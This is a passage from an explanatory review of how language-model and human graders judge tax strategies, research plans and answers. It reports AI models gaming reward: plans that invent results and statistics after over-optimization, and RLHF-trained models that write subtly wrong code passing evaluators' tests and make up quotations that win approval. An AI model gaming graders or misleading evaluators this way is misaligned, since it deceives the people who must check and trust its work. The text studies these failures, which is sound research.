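The expert gave full marks to 18 of the 72 strategies, or 25%. If o3 approved strategies at the same rates as in the planted-step test, it would approve 97% of those that work (*a*) and 33% of those that don't (*f*). Out of 100 strategies, that means approving 24 of the 25 that work and 25 of the 75 that don't. About half of its approvals would be mistakes, and its 49% approval rate would be about twice the true success rate (*t*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring *a* and *f* on a set that people have labeled, then solving for *t*. This corrects the estimated success rate but does not identify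 which 25 of the 49 approved strategies are bad.

### A new strategy, and what "works" meant

One of o1-preview's full-mark strategies appears to be new, because the researchers found no sign of it in court decisions, IRS documents or other sources. A grader that relied on resemblance to the known strategy, as the grader of single steps was told to, would have marked it down, so unfamiliarity is a poor reason to reject a plan.

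However, the strategy worked only in a limited sense. The expert gave the top grade to a plan with a defensible legal argument, and nobody has carried it out. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes a later article by the same three researchers, who call the strategy "probably a loser in court" and think it poses little danger to the Treasury. By their own test, it is viable but probably not correct.

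### The cost of an expert, and the trouble with having only one

Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, nine hours for each of 36 strategies costs at least $324,000. Grading a model's answers is also expensive, because an unfamiliar strategy requires legal research. Automated review costs far less. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about four cents for each planted error it caught, not counting the time someone would need to sort through its 512 comments.

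The study reports only one expert's verdicts on the 72 strategies, so nobody knows how far a second expert would have agreed. Blair-Stanek and colleagues acknowledge that the grading often required legal judgment calls. Evidence from law exams suggests that relying on one grader could matter. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means no random disagreement, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

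If the tax expert's grades were only as reliable as one professor's, even a perfect grader would correlate with them at about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58). Noise in the expert's grades could then explain some of the gap between 0.48 and 1, but 0.48 is still well below 0.76. The tax expert was probably more consistent than one professor, since whether a strategy works is a narrower question than how good an essay is. Noise in the expert's grades also would not explain why Claude never gave a zero.

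The format of a review can matter as much as the reviewer. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys assessed legal answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their rubric scores barely recovered the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.15. When they instead chose the better of two answers, the correlation rose to 0.91. But someone deciding whether to use a tax strategy needs to know whether it works, and choosing the better of two strategies doesn't establish that, because both may fail.

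### Graders in other expert fields

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the same leniency outside tax law. In that study, 14 models judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader with those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything (92.5%).

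Combining graders helped a little. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid comments, and a rule that let any four of the 14 models veto a comment caught 31%. Adding votes has limited benefit when the graders share the same bias.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of model-written answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance would give about 50%. The experts agreed among themselves 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four points in each field, or one question out of 25.

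In their explanations, the experts objected to outdated diet advice and to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, which one psychologist called "Like harmful, bad." GPT-4 often overlooked such faults and tended to favor more detailed answers, much as ChemCrow's grader had. Laypeople agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, more often than either group of experts. A grader like this can replace an untrained reader better than it can a specialist, although it costs less than either.

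Giving the grader an official rubric does not reliably solve the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment, and GPT-4o graded it on eight criteria taken from the examining committee's documents. Nagl reports that GPT-4o gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

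The rubric's weighting explains only part of this. Six criteria, worth 40 points, cover structure, wording and style, so a well-written judgment could earn those points regardless of its legal merits. But to reach 85, GPT-4o must also have given at least 45 of the 60 points for applying the right law and reasoning from the facts, so it missed the errors even on the criteria meant to catch them.

### Newer models

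Newer graders that answer narrower questions have done better. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), attorneys wrote yes-or-no criteria for each legal question, and three models applied them to 341 items. The models' chance-corrected agreement with the attorneys' majority verdict was between 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the attorneys. Nagl cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable.

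GPT-5.4, the grader the benchmark adopted, had 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives. These figures are consistent with its agreement score only if they are shares of all items. If so, it wrongly approved between 8% and 18% of the items the attorneys had marked as failing. That is much lower than o3's 33%, but checking one criterion is easier than deciding whether a whole strategy works.

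A model grader that agrees well with experts on human writing may not agree with them on plans written by models. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a single expert in grading German legal case solutions. The model passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models.

Nobody seems to have published Shelter Check results for newer models. The researchers have released only five of the 36 strategies, to keep the rest out of training data and away from people who want to avoid tax, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports the most similar test. It added a sentence to tax calculation problems that contradicted a stated fact, for example saying that a couple files jointly when the case says they file separately. Six models had to calculate the tax, or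 give no answer if the facts did not determine it.

The four models that were most accurate on the unaltered cases returned the original answer for 63% to 76% of the contradictory ones, without indicating that anything was wrong. When asked to check the facts instead, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions, including many they had not reported while calculating, and wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the unaltered cases.

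The check caught at least 95% of conflicts over joint or separate filing but only 30% to 59% of conflicts over dependents, which require knowing when a child legally counts as a dependent. Some of the dependent conflicts may not be true contradictions, but they are the cases most like Shelter Check's planted steps, because the conflict appears only when someone applies the law. The models were also bad at identifying whether a case was complete. Across all six, they reported missing facts in 80% of the unaltered cases, so a user who rejected every case flagged as incomplete would have thrown out most of the good ones.

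Even strong recent models often fail to get a tax question entirely right. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which scores answers against weighted checks, Claude Fable 5.1 earned between 73% and 88% in the four categories it led. It passed every check on only 49% of the questions, and no other model listed did better.

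## Research plans scored against rubrics

A rubric score like the one in Vals AI's tax test can also serve as a reward in training. The model writes plans, a grader counts the criteria each plan meets, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely. If the grader misses an unsound detail, the model may learn to include more details like it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied this method to research plans, which describe the experiments and analysis someone would use to investigate a question. They wanted an alternative to carrying out every plan because doing so is slow and expensive. In fields such as medicine, testing the flawed plans a model writes early in training would also be unethical.

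### From a published paper to a reward

The training material comes from published papers, and language models prepare all of it:

1. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three new ideas. For each idea it writes a research goal (the problem the researchers faced, without their solution), 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference answer that summarizes what the researchers did.
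2. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts each list to 10 criteria and keeps the best of the three sets.
3. The model in training, an open-weight model called Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it.
4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, which stays as it was before training, grades the plans. Unlike the model in training, it sees the criteria and the reference answer.
5. The training algorithm compares the eight scores and makes plans like the better ones more likely.

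The grader starts by listing the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each criterion, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part must cover everything in the criterion, give a detailed and specific solution, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid unnecessary cost and effort, raise no ethical problems, and be consistent with the rest of the plan. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation at all. The reward is then

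reward = (criteria met ÷ total criteria) − format penalty

This arrangement partly avoids the problem with EvaluatorGPT, which graded chemistry using the same knowledge that had produced it. The frozen copy has no more knowledge than the planner had at the start, but its criteria come from people who finished the project. A grader can more easily detect a missing control if a criterion names it.

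The format penalty applies mainly to plans longer than 750 words. In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, because a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria and because language-model graders tend to favor length. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

### A plan that meets all ten criteria and fails

One goal printed in the paper is to design a system that rewrites software tool documentation so that language models can use the tools better. The table gives an invented plan for this goal, with the criteria each step addresses. A full plan would describe each step in more detail.

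| Step of the invented plan | Criteria it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each night a scheduler checks every tool and, without human involvement, starts an update if the tool has changed. | Is fully automated; keeps up as tools change |
| A language model writes 5,000 test calls to the tool, learning from each failure and discarding calls too similar to earlier ones. | Works by trial and error; explores diverse uses |
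| The calls try each parameter at its limits, in combination with others and with invalid values. | Handles complex parameters and sources of error |
| A second model compares the tool's responses with the documentation and corrects contradictions, gaps and mistakes. | Revises the text using feedback; fixes inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate text |
| Three models from different companies attempt the same tasks with the new text, and the editor revises any passage that one of them misreads. | Works with various language models |
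| The cycle repeats until two successive versions nearly match. | Stops at the right point to prevent overfitting |
| All the tools share one tester and one editor, and unchanged tools need no work. | Scales to many tools without much extra cost |

Suppose the companies that run these tools allow 500 calls a day and change their tools about once a month. A cycle of 5,000 calls then takes ten days. If the text needs five cycles to settle, an update takes fifty days. The tool will have changed again by then, so the documentation never catches up. The plan's fatal error is the figure of 5,000 calls, which makes it look thorough.

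A criterion such as "the plan can finish updating a tool, within the provider's call limit, before the tool is likely to change again" would have caught this problem. Applying it requires grounding, because neither the goal nor the plan mentions the limit. A grader who knew the limit could also mark the plan down under the existing criterion about keeping up with changes, but the plan would still score 9 out of 10. Grok 4's plan for this goal, also printed in the paper, mentions call limits and proposes slowing the testing down to respect them, but none of the ten criteria specifically rewards this.

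The model that wrote the rubric was unlikely to include such a criterion. Its instructions were to list features that any good solution must have and to leave out criteria about final results. It also worked from a paper about a finished project, and such a paper may never mention the constraints that would have stopped a different plan.

About half of the ten criteria restate requirements already in the goal, so a plan can partly meet them by repeating the goal's wording. The grader's instructions warn against this, but the warning does not always work. The untrained model's plan claimed to need no human annotation, although one component had to learn from human-annotated documentation edits. Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues also used as a grader, passed the plan on full automation, citing the plan's own statement that it was automated. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the contradiction.

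### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues tested the trained model with 25 machine-learning experts, ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 goals, three of them compared the trained model's plan with the untrained model's. Each comparison was allotted 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons. They gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the untrained model's. A score of 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. They also answered more specific questions about each pair.

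| Which plan is better on this question? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements in the goal | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results if followed exactly | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more soundly and thoroughly | 72.5% |
| Makes it clearer what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Is more feasible | 36.4% |

The study defined "feasible" narrowly, as having fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, so the trained model's worse result in the last row does not show that its plans were less likely to work. The second row is closer to the usual meaning of "feasible", and the trained model did much better there. The experts therefore expected its plans to be more complicated and to give better results. These were only predictions, because Goel and colleagues did not carry out any of the plans.

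The experts also agreed with each other less than the headline result suggests. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of the 100 goals and the untrained model's plan for 2. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan regardless of the goal, the expected counts would be about 34 and 3 (0.7³ and 0.3³ of 100). Ties would change these figures somewhat, but the experts seem to have agreed on particular goals about as often as chance would predict. The study is therefore good evidence that the trained model's plans look better on average, but weak evidence about any particular plan.

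The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the criteria in the rubrics but is weak evidence that the rubrics are complete. In the documentation example, an expert could reasonably approve all ten criteria without noticing that none of them concerns call limits.

During a pilot, the team caught one of its paid expert annotators using a language model to do the work. The team then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to detect anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

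### Errors in highly rated plans

One of the plans that all three experts preferred has an error that would stop it from running. The goal was to design a training objective for a model of brain recordings, taken from several people with electrodes in different places. The trained model proposed contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent two versions of the same recording similarly and different recordings differently. The recordings to be told apart are called negatives. The proposed objective was

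loss = −log [ exp(sim(z_pos, z_ref)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_pos, z_neg)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two representations are, z_ref represents the original recording, z_pos an altered version of it and z_neg a negative, and τ is a scaling constant. The sum in the denominator runs over all the negatives. The plan takes them from three sources:

- other moments in the same person's recording
- the same moment in other people's recordings
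- other moments in the same person's recording, with the channels shuffled

It then excludes any pair with "overlapping channels or identical timepoints". Each channel is the signal from one electrode, so two samples from the same person have overlapping channels. This rules out the first and third sources. The second source always has identical timepoints, so it is ruled out too. Read literally, the rule leaves no negatives, so the denominator is zero and the loss is undefined.

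All three experts gave this plan 9 out of 10 and rated it more feasible than the alternative. None of them mentioned the exclusion rule in their written comments, though one praised the plan for specifying details such as the optimizer and the learning rate. The plan met 8 of the 10 criteria according to GPT-5, 7 according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2 according to Claude Sonnet 4. The plan cannot work as written, but a graduate student who tried to run it would probably discover the problem quickly and could fix it by relaxing the rule. A short test run would have been an easier way to look for the error than 45 minutes of reading.

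A second example comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which the team trained in the same way. The goal was to test whether a model gets better at grade-school math if its training data includes mistakes followed by corrections. Claude judged that the trained model's plan met 8 of the 10 criteria, compared with 4 for the untrained model's plan. Yet the higher-scoring plan includes these details:

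- It trains a model with 8 billion parameters using 32 billion arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one), training on a single token would take 48 billion.
- It trains on 10 billion tokens drawn from 100,000 problems that average 18.2 tokens each. Those problems contain only about 1.8 million tokens, so the model would see each one roughly 5,500 times.
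- It reports an "unexpected finding", with a statistical significance level, from an experiment that nobody has run.

The criteria for this goal required the plan to use the same number of training tokens and the same training settings in both conditions, define a performance measure and plan a statistical analysis. The plan has an entry for each of these. Simple arithmetic is enough to find the first two errors, but no criterion required the numbers to be possible.

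The reference answers also suggest that the score depends heavily on how a plan is written, so a vague summary of a successful project can score lower than a detailed plan that nobody has tried. Llama wrote these answers as summaries of completed research, with access to the criteria, but they met only 24.1% of the criteria when Claude graded them, compared with 29.7% for the trained Qwen3-4B's plans. Goel and colleagues explain that Llama's summaries were vague and left out important details.

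### What the graders saw, and where they disagreed

At the start of training, plans most often broke the guideline on detailed and specific solutions. Training improved this and, by Claude's grading, also reduced overlooked flaws and improved the justifications. But the plans became less efficient in cost and effort by Claude's grading, which the experts' answers about unnecessary complexity support. The frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans as increasingly efficient. It was poor at recognizing wasted effort, so the training did little to discourage it.

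Graders still often cited overlooked flaws. The paper prints in full how Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini graded the untrained model's plan for the documentation goal. They failed it on 22 of 30 judgments, citing overlooked flaws in 21 of them and cost in 5. But many of these flaws were missing features, such as a trial-and-error process. A grader can therefore cite the overlooked-flaws guideline often without having worked out whether the parts the plan does include would succeed.

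The three graders also agreed much less about soundness than about coverage. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was between 0.57 and 0.63 on whether a plan addressed everything in a criterion. It was between 0.20 and 0.34 for overlooked flaws, between 0.23 and 0.29 for consistency with the rest of the plan, and between 0.17 and 0.25 for cost. The guidelines most likely to expose an infeasible plan were therefore among those the graders applied least consistently.

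These graders wrongly approved plans less often than those in the tax and programming studies. When most of the experts said that a plan failed a criterion, the graders passed it 2% to 11% of the time. But the graders were strict in general, and also rejected more than half of the criteria that the experts said were met. Their instructions to be skeptical and look for weaknesses first probably helped keep false approvals low.

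However, this low rate comes from comparing the graders with lenient experts. The experts were also told to be strict, but they tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They therefore probably rejected only the criteria that a plan had plainly neglected. If an expert and a grader both miss an impossible number in a plan, the comparison counts that as a correct approval.

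### When a rising score stops meaning a better plan

Training can keep raising a score after the score stops tracking quality, which researchers call over-optimization. Goel and colleagues checked for this by having Claude grade plans from different stages of training. After about 120 training steps, scores from the frozen copy kept rising but Claude's stopped rising, so they used the version from step 100 as their main model.

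The plans for the documentation goal illustrate what the extra training did. Claude judged that the plan from step 40 met 3 criteria, the one from step 100 met 6, the one from step 180 met 2, and the one from step 260 met 1. The last two plans include invented results. The plan from step 260 describes an evaluation with more than 30 million model calls and a 34% reduction in tool failures, as if the work were already done. Goel and colleagues suggest that the frozen copy may have scored such figures favorably because they looked like specific detail. The length cap did not prevent this, because a figure such as "34%" takes up almost no space.

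This is only one goal, and the strongest evidence of over-optimization is that the two graders' scores diverged overall. A second grader can reveal over-optimization only if it detects flaws that the first one misses. Claude detected enough of them to show that training had gone too far, but it also gave 8 out of 10 to the math plan with the impossible numbers. Goel and colleagues point out that a company training the most capable model would have no stronger model to use as the second grader and would need human experts instead.

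### Results in other fields

The team also trained separate versions on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight subjects, including physics, economics and mathematics. No experts assessed the plans these versions produced. The table shows the average share of criteria met, as graded by Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini.

| Field | Untrained model | Model trained on that field |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% |
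| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 27.3% | 30.6% |

Goel and colleagues put the relative gains at 12% to 22%. The medical version also did better on the preprints than the version trained on preprints, with 32.1%. It probably learned habits that help in any field, such as including controls and explaining how to carry out each step, since medical papers are unlikely to have taught it much about physics or economics. Those habits can improve a plan, but they don't supply the facts its feasibility depends on.

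The graders' overall preferences make the gains outside machine learning less certain. Claude judged that the trained models' plans met more of the ten criteria in both medicine and the preprints, but when it compared the plans directly, without the criteria, it preferred the trained model's plan only 29% of the time in each field. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained models' plans in 56% to 69% of comparisons. Claude may be the worst judge of the three, since its overall preferences on the machine-learning plans matched the experts' majority only half the time.

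### Rubrics that leave feasibility out

Some rubrics deliberately leave out much of what makes a plan feasible. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could turn a short research idea into a plan, using 200 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. A language model extracted the idea and the plan from each paper and wrote yes-or-no questions for grading other plans. The researchers left out timelines, logistics and human expertise because a language model could not easily determine them. This makes the grading more reliable, but a plan that needs two years and an unavailable specialist may score as well as one a student could finish in a month.

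The questions fall into five sections: introduction, key literature, methods, initial experiments, and a last section on resources, compliance and ethics. A plan's score is the average of its five section scores. A plan could therefore fail every question about methods and initial experiments and still score 60%.

Huang and colleagues provide good evidence that people and models can apply such questions consistently. Two human annotators agreed on 88.4% of them. Language-model graders came close to the final human verdicts but erred toward leniency. The published accuracy figures imply a false approval rate of about 12% for o4-mini, the grader the team adopted, and about 28% for GPT-5-mini. The graders in Goel's study were strict, and the difference may come from the task. A typical question in *Idea2Plan* is whether the plan defines a certain kind of metric, whereas Goel's graders had to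 look for any violation of seven guidelines.

A more general difficulty is that rubrics divide a plan into separate criteria, but the parts of a plan depend on each other. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers use rubrics with language models, lists four properties of a rubric's criteria: they are explicit, organized, separable into independent units, and possible to verify. Separate criteria make grading easier, but the brain-recording plan fails because of how its parts combine. Each source of negatives is reasonable by itself, and so is the wish to exclude trivial comparisons. The guideline on consistency with the rest of the plan covers this sort of error, but the graders often disagreed about that guideline.

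Chen and colleagues also distinguish rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task itself, the behavior of models, or outside knowledge such as databases or professional standards. Goel's criteria come mostly from the task, along with general guidelines that draw on known weaknesses of model-written ideas. Call limits, prices and the computing power needed to train a model are outside knowledge, so a rubric could include them only if someone looked up the values and gave them to the grader.

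### Searching for answers that exploit the rubric

A developer can look for the gaps in a rubric before training exposes them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. One language model writes a rubric for a question, and another, the attacker, tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric until the answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

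One of their examples is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location. The invented plan for updating documentation is the same kind of attack.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. The better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time on average (counting ties as half), compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Writing out the bad answers mattered, since a version that looked for weaknesses without writing any answers reached only 71.7%. Models trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other rubrics.

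None of these tests used research plans, which would be harder for two reasons. First, the attack succeeds only if the judge recognizes that the answer is bad. A judge that overlooked the missing negatives in the brain-recording plan, as three experts apparently did, would have no reason to ask for a repair. Second, a repair might lower the bad answer's score only slightly. Yang and colleagues weight all criteria equally, so if the repair adds one criterion, a plan with a fatal error might drop from 10 out of 10 to 10 out of 11 and still outrank a workable plan with two minor omissions.

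### The case for rubrics

Goel and colleagues found that training with rubric rewards worked much better than some alternatives. It raised the share of criteria that Qwen3-4B met from 12.0% to 29.7%, while training the model to imitate the reference answers lowered the share to 3.4%. The imitation-trained model copied the style of the answers, even the same opening word, but began to miss explicit requirements in the goals. Rubric training reached only 20.9% without the criteria specific to each goal, and 19.8% without the seven general guidelines.

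These comparisons favor rubrics partly because the plans are also scored with a rubric. The team therefore had the three graders choose between plans directly, without the ten criteria. The graders preferred the version trained with both kinds of criteria 63% of the time over the one trained with general guidelines alone, and 69% of the time over the one trained with specific criteria alone. When judging feasibility alone, they preferred it only 16% and 29% of the time, respectively. Training with both kinds of criteria made the plans most thorough but also more complicated, the same trade-off that the human experts had noticed in the larger model.

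Rubrics are also cheap to apply and give specific feedback. In *Idea2Plan*, grading one plan with o4-mini cost about ten cents and showed which questions the plan failed, whereas an expert's overall score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show what to fix. Rubric grading may be enough for a researcher who wants ideas and will check the details anyway. But someone choosing which plans to fund or carry out needs to know whether the numbers add up and whether the resources are available, and the rubrics in these studies rarely required graders to check.

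## Answers trained to win human approval

Goel and colleagues trained a model using a rubric score as the reward, and after too much training some of its plans included invented results. Developers also train models to win approval from people, who miss errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch.

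The study used reading questions and short programs, not action plans. Both have an answer key, so the researchers could count how often people approved wrong answers before and after training, which is rarely possible with plans. But much like someone reading a plan, the evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether a confident text was right, and they could check only some of it.

### Correct, approved and rewarded

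Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. People rate the model's outputs or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely. Wen and colleagues separate three quantities in this process:

- *True correctness* is what the developer wants, such as a program that works.
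- *Human judgment* is what a person with limited time decides about the output.
- *The training reward* is a cheap automatic stand-in for human judgment, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much.

Training optimizes only the reward, so human ratings and true correctness improve only if they happen to rise with it. Sometimes the result is obviously bad, as when a summarizer trained on a word-overlap score wrote barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues looked for a less visible failure, in which human ratings rise with the reward but true correctness does not.

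Human judgment is also noisy, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major RLHF papers give no figures for how much their raters agreed.

### The two tasks

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model had to choose one answer and argue for it. The programming problems were difficult algorithm exercises with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Meta's Llama 2 answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

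For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers then rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Passing these tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

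Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The team had hired more people but dismissed those who cheated, were careless or accepted the model's arguments blindly. A reading verdict earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. A fully confident verdict on a program earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

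### More approval, about the same accuracy

In all three set-ups, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The false approval rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
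| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

For programs, approval and errors rose by almost exactly the same amount, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, errors rose by about 16 points and approval by only 6, so the evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers than before. Their final error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss, though this may be partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

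The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, up from 540. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each set-up made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people.

The reward seems to be responsible. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less. On the reading task, these models often gave unconvincing arguments, and evaluators tended to mark them "not sure".

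### How errors become convincing

This can happen even if the raters get no worse. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain an obvious error and half a subtle one, and raters miss 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. Their false approval rate is 45%. Training on their approval discourages obvious errors much more strongly than subtle ones, so afterwards perhaps 10% of the wrong answers contain an obvious error and 90% a subtle one. The false approval rate is then 73%, although the raters still catch each kind of error as often as before. The rate depends on the model as well as the raters, so a rate measured before training may be much too low afterwards.

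The programming task is the clearest example. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but its programs could still pass them because people tend to write similar, simple tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full test set, while the trained model's passed only 32.6%. Evaluators noticed a missing condition in the first program because its structure was clear. They could not follow the second program, so they relied on three tests of their own, all of which it passed.

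On the reading task, both models invented quotations, but the trained model's were more relevant to its argument. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with a made-up quotation that cited an economic study and a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. An evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

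The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch than invented quotations, because someone who looks for them in the passage will find them. A reference in an action plan can mislead in the same way, because checking that the source exists doesn't show whether it supports the step.

### Short deadlines and a confident tone

A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at a normal speed, so nobody could read it properly in three minutes. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question, which suggests that most of the errors could be found. But every evaluator had the same limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer one would have helped.

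*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a better test of tone. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid the instruction from the people who checked the answers. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
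|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in the authoritative answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors, but that doesn't explain why the crowdworkers missed so many in the authoritative ones.

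The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. They therefore typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which would make it difficult to look up every claim.

People also gave higher quality scores to answers they perceived as more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such scores could therefore learn to favor a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

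### A dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their result as something that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper. They went through the code and found two serious problems with the reading task:

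- The reward model never received the passage, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. It could only judge how good the argument sounded.
- The model in training received only the beginning of the passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, that part did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

In a rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had learned to guess and then defend the guess. An appendix to the original paper lists no passage among the reward model's inputs, but it also lists none for the model being trained, so a reader could easily have missed the problem.

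Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model (Llama 3.1), gave it the full passage and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but not why its accuracy fell in the original set-up.

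The original version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. They add that much training software cuts off long inputs. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended but accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

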